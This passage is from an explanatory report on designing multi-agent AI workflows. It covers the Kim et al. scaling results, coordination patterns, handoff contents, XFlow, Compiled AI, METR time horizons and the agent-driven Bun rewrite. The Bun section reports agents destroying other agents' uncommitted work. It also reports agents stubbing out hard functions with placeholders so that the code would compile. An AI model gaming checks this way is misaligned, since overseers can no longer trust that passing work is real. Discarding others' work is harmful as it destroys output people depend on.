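| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% to −39.1% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the results vary so much that this average is little help in choosing a design. These percentage changes are relative to the single agent's score. The centralised design raised the financial analysis score from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the independent design lowered the PlanCraft score from 56.8% to 17.0%, so the loss was larger than the gain in percentage points.

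Kim and colleagues use two traces to explain the contrast. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary.

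In the finance trace, a single agent searched for news of a merger, searched for company filings, and then followed further leads one at a time, but it did not search broadly enough. The centralised system assigned the news, the filings and the effect on operations to different agents. These agents did not have to wait for one another's results, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The researchers picked these traces as illustrations, but the explanation is plausible and fits the scores on both benchmarks.

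The claim of equal compute is less well supported. The paper states that all the designs had the same average budget of reasoning tokens, but it also reports that the multi-agent designs used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as the single agent. The iteration limits also differed. The single agent could take at most ten iterations, while the three decentralised agents could each take three in each of three rounds, or 27 in all, and the three subagents in the centralised design could take up to 45.

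By the rule in the audit above, the losses on PlanCraft are stronger evidence than the gains on financial analysis. Several agents together did worse at planning than one, even though they could do more work. On the financial tasks, some of the gain may have come from the extra work, and the only way to find out how much is to test a single agent with a larger allowance.

### The 45% threshold

A simpler rule from the same study is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A sensible reason for this is that a single agent that already does well leaves few failures for others to correct, while coordination still adds overhead.

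The number comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts each configuration's score from features such as the number of tools and agents. Simplified, and with every variable measured in standard deviations from its average, the effect of adding agents is

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score. The effect reaches zero when P is 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above average, which Kim and colleagues convert to a score of about 45%. The conversion looks slightly off, because single agents averaged about 46% across the study, and a point above the average can't be lower than that.

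A larger problem is that the data give only a very rough estimate of the threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so even if the 0.236 were exactly right, the threshold could be anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

The 0.236 is uncertain too. It looks statistically significant (p = 0.004) if all 260 configurations count as independent. But they come from only six benchmarks, and configurations on the same benchmark tend to have similar results. When Kim and colleagues allow for this, the p-value rises to 0.105, above the usual limit of 0.05. They still call the threshold effect their most robust finding, but the result that remains significant after their correction is that all designs tend to score higher on tasks where a single agent scores higher, which doesn't show whether more agents help.

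The researchers also checked the threshold on the last two benchmarks they added, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and report that it predicted the outcome in 94% of 16 cases. Their published scores match that figure, 15 out of 16, if the single agent is compared with the best of the four multi-agent designs, but this gives the multi-agent side four chances to score well by luck. If the single agent is compared with their average instead, the threshold is right in 13 of the 16.

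Luck can affect these scores because each configuration had only 20 tasks per benchmark, so one task changes a score by five percentage points. GPT-5 scored 30% alone on Terminal-Bench and 50% in the hybrid design, but the confidence intervals overlap, at 10% to 50% and 30% to 70%. The paper says eight models were tested on these benchmarks, but it lists scores for nine and includes all nine in its averages.

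The benchmark averages don't follow the threshold closely either. On Workbench, a single agent scored 62.9%, yet the decentralised design did slightly better. On Terminal-Bench, a single agent scored only 34.4%, yet three of the four multi-agent designs did worse. A high single-agent score is a reason to doubt that more agents will help, but the 45% threshold isn't reliable enough to decide by itself.

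The regression explains about 37% of the variation in scores among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler model using only the language model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination add almost no predictive power. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), a post on Google's research blog, gave an R² of 0.513, but that came from an earlier version of the analysis with 180 configurations and four benchmarks.

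According to both versions, the regression picks the best design for 87% of configurations that weren't used to fit it. Those configurations came from the same benchmarks as the data used to fit it, which makes the task easier than choosing a design for a new kind of work.

### The 17-fold error amplification

Kim and Liu also wrote that independent agents "amplified errors by 17.2x", while an orchestrator limited this to 4.4 times. They described the measure as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. It can't mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often as a single agent, because single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks on average, and 17 times that is more than 100%.

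The full paper instead defines the measure as an estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' traces, of how much extra computational work coordination failures cause. It also defines a plain ratio of failure rates, which it puts at about 1.1 to 1.3. On average, independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agent's rate. The centralised design failed about as often as the single agent on average, with a ratio of 1.01.

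In the regression, the amplification term has a p-value of 0.658, so it doesn't help predict performance once the other features are included. Its interaction with the single agent's score is significant but hard to interpret. The researchers gave each of the five designs one amplification value for all benchmarks, so the regression can't separate the effect of amplification from the other differences between the designs.

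The comparison suggests that this study's independent design was poor. Its last step only joined the agents' outputs, without a vote or a check for contradictions, so the result isn't evidence against running several agents separately and comparing their answers.

### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier, and better models could strengthen or weaken the case for using several agents. A stronger single agent makes fewer mistakes for other agents to correct and may handle a long task without dividing it. But stronger models may also write better instructions for subagents and better summaries of what the subagents found. Yan gives such improvements as one reason Cognition changed its mind.

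Kim and colleagues also tested three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus. GPT-5.2 scored 45% as a single agent and 48% with the best of four multi-agent designs. Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50%, and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. So two of the three models still gained a good deal from working in groups, at least when judged by their best design. The regression predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, but it wasn't best for any of them.

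The exact percentages, the 45% threshold and the ranking of designs are therefore unlikely to hold for the models available in late 2026. The contrast between the two traces is more likely to last, because it depends on the tasks. No matter how good the model is, an agent can't make the wall before the blocks are on the grid, but it can read a company's filings without waiting for the news. Token prices and the cost of each failure also change, so a team should repeat its own comparison when it adopts a new model.

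### The invoice office

In the invented office, reading the fields leaves almost no work to divide among several agents. An invoice is short, and one agent already gets 97% of them right. A second agent could still be worth testing as a checker. Matching an invoice to a purchase order resembles the diorite wall because it is a short sequence in which each step needs the result of the last.

Resolving mismatches is a better candidate, since different agents can search the contract, the delivery records and the email separately. Suppose 100 invoices a week have a mismatch, and the office tests three arrangements on 200 old mismatches whose explanations it knows.

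| Arrangement | Correct explanations out of 200 | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with its usual budget | 120 (60%) | £0.20 |
| An orchestrator and three subagents | 136 (68%) | £0.80 |
| One agent with the same budget as the multi-agent system | 134 (67%) | £0.80 |

The office should give its single agent the larger budget rather than use four agents, which would take more work to maintain and diagnose. Compared with the single agent on its usual budget, the multi-agent system costs £60 more a week and explains eight more mismatches, which is worth £96 if each explanation saves £12 of a clerk's time. But the single agent with the larger budget explains seven more for the same £60, and a difference of two cases in 200 could easily be chance. The office should also compare the wrong explanations, in case one arrangement makes more expensive mistakes.

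The office would have skipped the test if it had followed the 45% threshold, because the single agent already scored 60%. That would have led to the right choice here, but the evidence for the threshold is too weak to replace a test on the office's own cases.

A few mismatches may still justify several agents. If a disputed bill depends on a 300-page contract and two years of deliveries, one agent may run out of context and lose details from the start of its search. The office can collect such bills and compare one agent with several on them separately, since an average over 200 ordinary mismatches would hide any gain. If subagents help, they should only read the records, and one agent should draft the query so that the supplier doesn't receive contradictory letters.

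## Connecting agents into one workflow

How agents pass information to each other is a separate choice from which agents to use. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026) describes four systems that use the same agents, including a document parser, a field extractor and a confidence scorer, and differ only in how those agents work together.

Developers use different names for similar arrangements. The table matches seven common patterns with the five in Anthropic's April 2026 guide and the five that Microsoft builds into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. Some matches are approximate.

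| Pattern | Path of the information | Anthropic's name | Microsoft's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Each step passes its result to the next | None | Sequential |
| Router | One step chooses which specialist gets the case | None | Handoff |
| Parallel workers | Several agents work on separate pieces at once | Agent teams | Concurrent |
| Orchestrator with subagents | A lead agent assigns parts and collects the results | Orchestrator-subagent | Magentic |
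| Producer with checker | Work goes back and forth until the checker accepts it | Generator-verifier | None |
| Shared workspace | Every agent reads and writes the same store | Shared state | Group chat |
| Event messages | Each agent receives the kinds of message it subscribes to | Message bus | None |

### Which tasks suit each pattern

A chain suits work with a known order, such as reading an invoice, matching it and drafting the payment. But information only moves forward, so if the matching agent receives a wrong order number, it can't send the invoice back to the reading agent unless someone has built a way to do so. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) also recommends keeping the work in one session when each step needs the full output of the steps before it.

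A router is useful when cases need different treatment. In an example from *Agentic Business Process Management Systems* (2026), a supervising agent sends billing questions to a finance agent, technical problems to a support agent and legal questions to a compliance agent. The usual failure is a wrong classification, which can be hard to notice because the wrong agent may still give a plausible answer.

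Parallel workers suit jobs with independent pieces. Anthropic's example is moving a large program to a new framework, with each agent responsible for one service. Each agent keeps its context between assignments, so it builds up information about its service. If the pieces turn out to overlap, two agents may make incompatible changes because neither has any information about the other's work. Agents also finish at different times, so the coordinator has to handle partial results.

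An orchestrator is useful when someone has to read the case before dividing it, as with a large disputed bill. Subagents communicate only through the orchestrator, so one subagent's finding reaches another that needs it only if the orchestrator identifies it as relevant and passes it on. If the subagents run one after another, the office also pays for several agents without getting an answer any sooner.

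A checker suits work with explicit criteria, such as a letter to a supplier that must state the right amount and cite the right order. The checker either accepts the letter or returns it with a list of specific faults. If it is told only to judge whether the letter is good, it will tend to approve everything. The two agents can also keep passing the letter back and forth when the producer can't fix a fault, so the loop needs a limit on attempts, after which the case goes elsewhere, usually to a person.

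In a shared workspace, agents can use each other's findings immediately. This suits open-ended research, where one agent may find an academic paper that leads another to investigate a company. If one agent stops, the others can keep working. However, agents may duplicate each other's work or keep responding to each other's findings endlessly. Anthropic recommends a stopping rule, such as a time budget or a set number of rounds with no new findings.

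Event messages suit work whose order nobody can predict. In a security system, for example, an alert about a stolen password might go to one agent and an alert about network traffic to another. A team can add a new agent without changing the rest. But a single alert can set off a cascade across five agents, which makes it hard to reconstruct what happened. If the router drops a message, the alert goes unhandled, and the failure is easy to miss because nothing crashes.

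### Where to start

Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator and subagents for most uses because this setup handles the widest range of problems with the least coordination. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), an independent paper on agent architecture, also favours a hierarchy, but mainly because it makes clear who is responsible and is easier to oversee. According to the paper, agents that negotiate as equals are harder to audit. It also says that chains, and parallel work whose results are combined at the end, are often easier to evaluate because each stage has a clear boundary and a defined output.

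Both sources favour a hierarchy, but a chain is easier to evaluate, which is a reason to prefer it when the steps are known. In the hypothetical invoice office, the main route should be a chain controlled by ordinary code, which could send the few bills with very long contracts to an orchestrator. Anthropic reports that working systems often combine patterns.

Developers must also choose how much of the workflow to fix in advance. In Microsoft's Magentic pattern, they supply a goal, a manager agent and a set of specialist agents, and the manager decides how the group works. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) contrasts this with a workflow graph that developers build themselves. The manager can adapt to an unexpected case, but with a graph, someone can inspect every permitted route before the system runs.

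### What a handoff should contain

In any pattern, the receiving agent starts with only the context it gets. A good handoff includes the task, what is already known and when to stop. In this invented example, the reading agent passes an invoice from Harlow Packaging to the matching agent.

| Part | Good handoff | Defective handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Find the purchase order for this invoice. Do not resolve any differences. | Match this and sort out any problems. |
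| Inputs and sources | Supplier: Harlow Packaging (page 1, confirmed in supplier list). Total: £1,842.00 (page 2). Order number: 48163 (page 1). Scan attached. | Harlow Packaging, £1,842, order 48163. |
| Decisions already made | Not a duplicate: code found no earlier invoice with this number from Harlow. | Missing |
| Output format | Order number or "none"; result as "match", "mismatch" or "unsure"; list of differences. | Missing |
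| Uncertainty | The last digit of the order number is smudged and could be 3 or 8. | Missing |
| Permissions | Read purchase orders and delivery records. No changes or emails. | Missing |
| Stopping condition | Stop when an order agrees on supplier, items and total, or after ten lookups. Then return the result. | Missing |

Suppose orders 48163 and 48168 both exist, both from Harlow, for £1,560 and £1,842 respectively. With the defective handoff, the matching agent looks up only 48163 and concludes that the invoice is £282 too high. Because it has been instructed to sort out problems, it could then draft a letter disputing a correct bill. With the good handoff, it checks both numbers and finds that 48168 matches the invoice.

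Noting the smudged digit is more useful than giving a general confidence score because it gives the matching agent something specific to check. If the extracted fields make no sense, the agent can look at the attached scan. Recording who made each decision also helps, since a later agent may have good reason to recheck another model's guess but shouldn't overturn a clerk's decision.

Agents can hand off work through a file. In one of Anthropic's examples, one subagent writes a software interface design to a file, a second builds from that file, and a third writes tests. Each stage finishes before the next begins. The file also leaves a record that a person can inspect, which may not be true of a summary inside an agent's context.

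The permissions line states what the agent can do, but the harness still has to enforce the limits. The output format should also let the agent report that it found nothing. Anthropic's sample instructions for a code reviewer include this option so that the reviewer doesn't invent a problem.

### What ordinary software must supply

Code should check the format of every handoff before the next agent receives it. It can reject a missing total, an impossible date or a result other than "match", "mismatch" or "unsure", and send the error back to the agent to correct. These checks won't catch false content in a valid format, such as order 48163.

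The workflow also needs saved state, a record of which steps have finished and what they produced. If the matching agent crashes, the software can restart from the saved invoice reading. Without that record, it would have to read the invoice again and might get a different result. The software should also save which versions of the instructions and model it used, because a case may pause for days while a clerk waits for a supplier's reply, and either could change in that time.

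Restarting is riskier when a step affects the outside world. Suppose a clerk approves Harlow's payment and the office's software sends the request to the bank, but the connection fails before a reply arrives. The bank may or may not have paid, so sending the request again could pay Harlow twice, and giving up could leave the bill unpaid.

The standard solution is an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended action. The software creates the key when the clerk approves the payment, saves it, and sends the same key with every attempt, including retries. If the bank's system supports such keys, it recognises the repeated request and returns the original result without paying again. If it doesn't, the software should look up the payment's status and pass the case to a person if the answer is unclear. Emails to suppliers need similar protection, although a duplicate email does less harm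 than a duplicate payment.

Limits on time and cost should cover the whole workflow as well as each agent. If an orchestrator, its subagent and the search tool each allow three attempts, one failing search could run 27 times without any part exceeding its own limit. The office could set total limits of £2 and ten minutes for each mismatch. When either limit is reached, the software would save the work so far and pass it to a clerk.

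Finally, each piece of shared data needs one owner. In the invoice office, only the reading agent could change the extracted total, and only the matching agent could change the matched order. Other agents could read these values or report a problem with them. Without a single owner, two agents can open the same record and make different changes, and the last to save erases the other's work. Where several agents must write to the same record, the software can attach a version number and refuse any change based on an old version.

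### XFlow: the protocol as a program

Many systems leave rules like these in the agents' instructions and rely on the models to follow them. *XFlow* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) turns the rules into a program. The workflow's author writes a document that combines ordinary prose for the agents with short blocks of code, which specify every shared value, the agents that may read or write it, the permitted next steps and the point where responsibility passes to someone else.

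Before any agent runs, a compiler checks the document for errors such as a missing value or a route to a stage that doesn't exist. While the workflow runs, an agent's output starts as "proposed", becomes "validated" when it passes format checks, and becomes "committed" when it meets any further condition, such as a person's approval. If an earlier value changes, the system marks the values that depend on it as out of date. In the invoice office, correcting an order number would mark the old match as out of date.

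Li, Peng and colleagues tested XFlow on a successor to Yao and colleagues' customer service test. Using two models, they ran the same basic agent with and without the protocol and measured whether it completed the task and followed the company's rules.

| Model and type of task | Completed the task | Followed the rules | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, retail | 65.5% → 63.2% | 96.5% → 100% | 63.2% → 63.2% |
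| Qwen3.5-9B, airline | 61.2% → 62.0% | 91.8% → 100% | 56.2% → 62.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, telecom | 56.1% → 56.1% | 77.2% → 82.5% | 43.3% → 46.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, retail | 87.6% → 85.8% | 95.6% → 99.1% | 83.7% → 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, airline | 81.6% → 85.7% | 87.8% → 93.9% | 71.6% → 80.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 99.1% → 100% | 63.7% → 100% | 63.1% → 100% |

The main gain was in following the rules. In one airline case, a customer asked to change a passenger's name, and both the basic agent and the agent using XFlow ended with the correct name. The basic agent asked whether the passenger's date of birth was still correct and treated the answer as permission to change the booking, while the agent using XFlow waited until the customer had explicitly approved the change.

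Gains on other tests were smaller. On questions about very long collections of documents, XFlow raised one system's accuracy from 59.3% to 61.7% with Qwen and from 74.8% to 75.7% with DeepSeek. On SWE-bench Verified, the programming test whose faults OpenAI had already reported, DeepSeek's score rose from 77.4% to 79.8%. XFlow can make an agent try again when its own tests fail, so some of that gain may come from the extra attempts.

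These results are better evidence for enforcing rules in code than for any particular way of coordinating agents, because the customer service and programming tests each wrapped the protocol around a single agent. The scoring rules also came from the same company policies that the protocol was meant to enforce, so a large improvement in compliance was partly to be expected.

An XFlow workflow can follow only routes that someone has declared. Whoever writes the protocol has to divide the job into stages in advance, which Li, Peng and colleagues acknowledge may be difficult for exploratory work. Writing a protocol also takes more effort than writing instructions. Within each stage, though, an agent can still reason and use its permitted tools freely.

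### Compiled AI: write once, then run fixed code

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the model even less freedom. A person writes a specification of the workflow, and a model turns it into short functions that fit into tested templates. The code must pass checks for security, syntax, successful execution and correct answers on known examples. If it fails, the model tries again. Once the code passes, it runs the workflow without a model choosing any of the steps.

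The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 for two tests. The first had 400 tasks that required the system to choose the right software function and fill in its inputs. The method succeeded on 384 (96%), and the checks caught the other 16 before the code went into use. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, compared with 552 for each direct model call, so the method saved tokens after about 17 runs of the same workflow. Over 1,000 runs, direct calls used about 57 times as many tokens.

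The second test used 5,680 invoices, many poorly scanned and with different layouts. Fixed code without a model got only 20.3% of the key fields right, compared with 80.0% for a direct model call. Trooskens and colleagues report this gap as 80 percentage points, but their figures give about 60. They then tried fixed code that called a model only to extract the fields. This matched the direct call on key fields, at 80.0%, and did better on line items, at 80.4% compared with 74.5%.

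That version had a median time of 2.7 seconds per invoice, less than half the 6.3 seconds for the direct call. But about 10% of invoices needed retries, some lasting up to three minutes, which raised its average to 10.3 seconds. These delays would be a problem for a clerk waiting for an invoice, though perhaps not for an office that processes them overnight.

The savings from the first test don't transfer to invoices, because the system still has to call a model to read each one. Running the steps in a fixed order didn't improve the accuracy of the key fields either. Fixed code repeats any mistake it contains on every run, so it still needs good test cases. Most of the researchers work for XY.AI Labs, a company with an interest in automating business processes, so independent tests would be useful.

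Compiled AI can't discover a new step while handling a case. If an invoice needs an email search that the specification left out, the code can't add one. Trooskens and colleagues recommend the method for well-specified, high-volume work, and ordinary agents when the steps have to be worked out during the case. By that advice, the invoice office would use fixed code to read and match invoices and an agent to handle unusual mismatches.

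### Rewriting Bun

A much larger example comes from Bun, a program that developers use to run and build JavaScript software. In May 2026, agents translated its 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes how he supervised the work. He used an early version of Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and now employs him.

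Sumner wanted to reduce crashes and memory leaks, and Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. He chose a close translation over a redesign so that the team could still recognise the code and compare its behaviour with the original.

Sumner began with about three hours of discussion with Claude, which produced a guide for translating patterns from Zig to Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should remain in memory, and other agents reviewed their proposals. Sumner tried the process on three files before translating all 1,448.

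Over the 11 days he used about 50 workflows, each a loop with a specific job such as translating files, fixing compiler errors or repairing failed tests. At the busiest point, four ran at once with 16 agents each. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught, for example, code that compiled without an error but freed a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it.

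The full run went wrong after about two minutes. All the agents shared one working copy of the code, which had no owner, and some began running commands that set aside or discarded uncommitted changes, including other agents' work. Sumner banned those commands in the workflow's instructions and later divided the agents among four copies.

Later, agents that were supposed to make the code compile replaced some difficult functions with empty placeholders and wrote long comments justifying awkward workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours. When he found a fault, he generally changed the workflow that produced it instead of correcting the code by hand. Instructions weren't enough to keep tests from exhausting the machine's resources, so he used the operating system to limit memory and processor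 use. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

### Why Bun's existing tests mattered

The finished change added about a million lines, far more than one person could carefully review in 11 days. Sumner read some of the code alongside the original and checked that the reviewing agents were catching differences. But his main evidence was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they could run on either the Zig or the Rust version without a rewrite.

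The agents had a definition of correct behaviour in tests they hadn't written, and each failing test gave them something to fix. Compiler errors had also given them a list of work earlier, when the workflow divided about 16,000 errors among 64 agents. Two days after the first full run on Bun's test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six supported platforms and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests.

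Passing the tests didn't prove that the two versions behaved identically. Sumner later listed 19 known faults that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, it checked a condition and also updated a list. In Rust, the build for developers still ran the line, but the build for users omitted it, so some web projects stopped refreshing correctly when their code changed.

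In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three conditions for repeating the project: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely strong test suite, and a willingness to spend a lot on tokens. The invoice office might meet the first condition, but it has nothing close to Bun's test suite for checking explanations of why a supplier's bill is too high.

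### What a self-reported case cannot show

Sumner estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at public prices and would have taken three engineers a year by hand. Nobody did the work by hand for comparison, so the time estimate is an experienced engineer's guess. The case also doesn't show how much the model, the workflow, the tests and Sumner's own knowledge each contributed. A single agent might have done the same job more slowly for less money, or failed completely.

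Sumner works for the company that sells the model, and people are less likely to publish detailed accounts of similar projects that failed. His list of regressions includes only the ones people had found. Still, outsiders can check some of his claims. Willison (2026) searched his installed copy of Claude Code in July and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which supports Sumner's statement that the new version was already in use.

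The 11 days ended when Sumner merged the code. The team announced the stable release 14 weeks later, on 20 August, in *Bun 1.4* (2026). Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* documents missed release dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests, which are proposed changes awaiting a decision. The rewrite may not have caused the delay, since the release also contained many new features. Still, a team planning a similar project should allow time between passing its tests and trusting the result enough to release it.

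## How errors accumulate across steps and what checks remove

Suppose each of the four stages in the invented invoice office (reading the fields, matching to a purchase order, resolving mismatches and drafting the payment) gets 97% of its cases right. Of 1,000 invoices, 970 are correct after the first stage, 941 after the second, 913 after the third and 885, or 88.5%, after the fourth. About 115 invoices end up wrong, even though each stage gets only 3% of its cases wrong.

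If each step succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, and nothing repairs a mistake, a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 97% a step, the chance of success falls below half at step 23. At 99% this happens at step 69, and at 99.9% at step 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) argues that short tests can make progress look slower than it is, because a small gain in accuracy per step can greatly lengthen the jobs a model can finish.

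### What the formula leaves out

Later steps sometimes repair earlier mistakes. Suppose the matching agent detects half of the misread invoices, perhaps because the order belongs to another supplier, and rereads the scans. About 101 invoices then end up wrong instead of 115. Some mistakes do no harm. A misspelt item description counts as an error under the office's rule that every field must be right, but the supplier still gets the right amount.

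Steps also differ in difficulty. About 100 of the office's invoices have a mismatch each week, and in the invented comparison of agents above, a single agent on its usual budget explained 60% of them. At that rate, the third stage gets 40 cases wrong, while each of the other stages gets about 30 wrong. The total hardly changes from when the third stage was 97% accurate, with 876 invoices in 1,000 coming out right, but the third stage is now the first one to improve because it makes the most errors.

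A single problem can also cause errors at several stages. If 30 bad scans among 1,000 invoices caused every error at all four stages, 970 invoices would still come out right. If no invoice had more than one error, 880 would. So if an office knows only that each stage is 97% accurate across all invoices, it can conclude that the whole process is between 88% and 97% accurate. To narrow that range, it has to track individual invoices through all four stages.

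A mistake that spreads from one stage to the next doesn't add to the number of wrong invoices, because the invoice was wrong already. It makes the mistake more expensive and harder to spot, as with the courteous letter based on a misread order number. (Kim and colleagues' 17-fold amplification figure doesn't measure this, as explained earlier.)

### Ord's constant failure rate

The steps in a long piece of work are hard to count, so researchers often use time instead. METR, a research organisation, gives agents software tasks and estimates how long a skilled person would need for each, usually by timing people on them. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work by itself. When agents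 succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by how long the task would take a person. This is the step formula with minutes in place of steps. If an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour, meaning that it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, its success rate would halve with each additional hour, to 25% on two-hour tasks and 12.5% on three-hour tasks.

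The model predicts other horizons as well. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is 0.5^(t/T). Setting this to 0.8 gives

t = T × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32T

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured 15 minutes and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes.

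Claude Opus 4.5 fits Ord's model much less well. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that, on METR's original set of tasks, Claude's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 0.09. For the same 50% horizon, Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes.

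### How solid the 27 minutes are

METR estimates an agent's 80% horizon by fitting an S-shaped curve to its results on tasks of all lengths. A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon (METR, 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*). As a test, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. The model's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better.

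The 27-minute figure also predates a correction. Until 3 March 2026, METR's method included a term that made every curve too shallow. This term generally lowered 80% horizons and, for strong models, raised 50% horizons, so it reduced the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon.

Other reasonable curves would raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be 0.29, close to Ord's prediction. The true ratio is probably lower, because these are the largest changes METR found for recent models, not corrected values for this one. Still, the choice of curve could account for much of the gap.

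The data are also limited. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 110 to 1,268 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on the original task suite, which had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. One of the original work's main authors wrote in a January 2026 post for METR that many people overstate how precise these measurements are.

Still, other models besides Claude Opus 4.5 fall below Ord's prediction. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of about 0.17 to 0.25.

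### What a low ratio rules out

A low ratio is evidence against a single failure rate for all tasks, but the rate could still be constant within each task and differ between tasks. Suppose that at every length, half the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 20 hours. The agent would succeed on 80% of 14-minute tasks and 50% of 87-minute tasks. The ratio of these lengths is 0.16, half the value expected from a single rate, even though the failure rate is constant within each task.

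Tasks of similar length do seem to differ this much, a possibility Ord had mentioned in a footnote to his original paper. When METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded every time on about a third of them and failed every time on about another third. If each task had a 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row.

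Ord later gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate for a different reason. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last. The chance of success is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ), where s sets the time scale. The failure rate stays constant over time if k is 1, falls if k is lower and rises if k is higher. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

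*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the curve. In the invented mixture above, hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and nearly all the successes on long tasks come from easy tasks. The average failure rate therefore appears to fall with length even though each task's rate is constant. Such a mixture could produce any ratio of a quarter or less on METR's type of curve.

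Repeated attempts can help distinguish the two explanations. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a similar two-hour task, and this holds for any mixture of tasks. If the failure rate falls during a task, failure is less likely in the second hour than in the first, so two successes at a one-hour task should be as likely as one success at a task longer than two hours.

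Zhao found the opposite for the five leading models on METR's original suite. Typically, succeeding twice at a task was as likely as succeeding once at a task only about 1.3 times as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. But on the newer suite, the effect wasn't clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The method also assumes that repeated attempts are independent, and the result could just mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a human needs. It is still unclear whether agents become more or less likely to fail as they work through a task.

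The choice between the two curves matters most to someone who needs high reliability. Ord points out that Hamilton's curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the length that METR's curve gives, and the two fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short. It also warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure 50% horizons above 16 hours. A team that needs an agent to be right 99% of the time can't work out from a published horizon how long its tasks can be, so it should test the agent on tasks of the length it will handle.

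### Mistakes that stay in the context

Failures might become more frequent partly because an agent's mistakes stay in its context. Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed for a long task, so they only had to carry out the steps. The models made more mistakes when their context contained errors from earlier turns, and the length of the context didn't fully explain this. Larger models had the same problem. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect.

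This affects a run only after its first mistake, so it doesn't change the chance of a flawless run. An agent that has misread one total may be more likely to misread the next and less likely to recover. The result suggests that the invoice office should start each invoice with a fresh context. After a clerk corrects a mistake, the harness could also restart the step from the corrected record and keep the failed attempt only in the trace.

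### Adding a checker

The office could add a checker after each of the four 97%-accurate stages. If each checker catches 80% of the errors and clerks repair all of those, each stage passes on errors in 0.6% of its cases instead of 3%. Since 0.994⁴ is 97.6%, about 24 invoices in 1,000 stay wrong.

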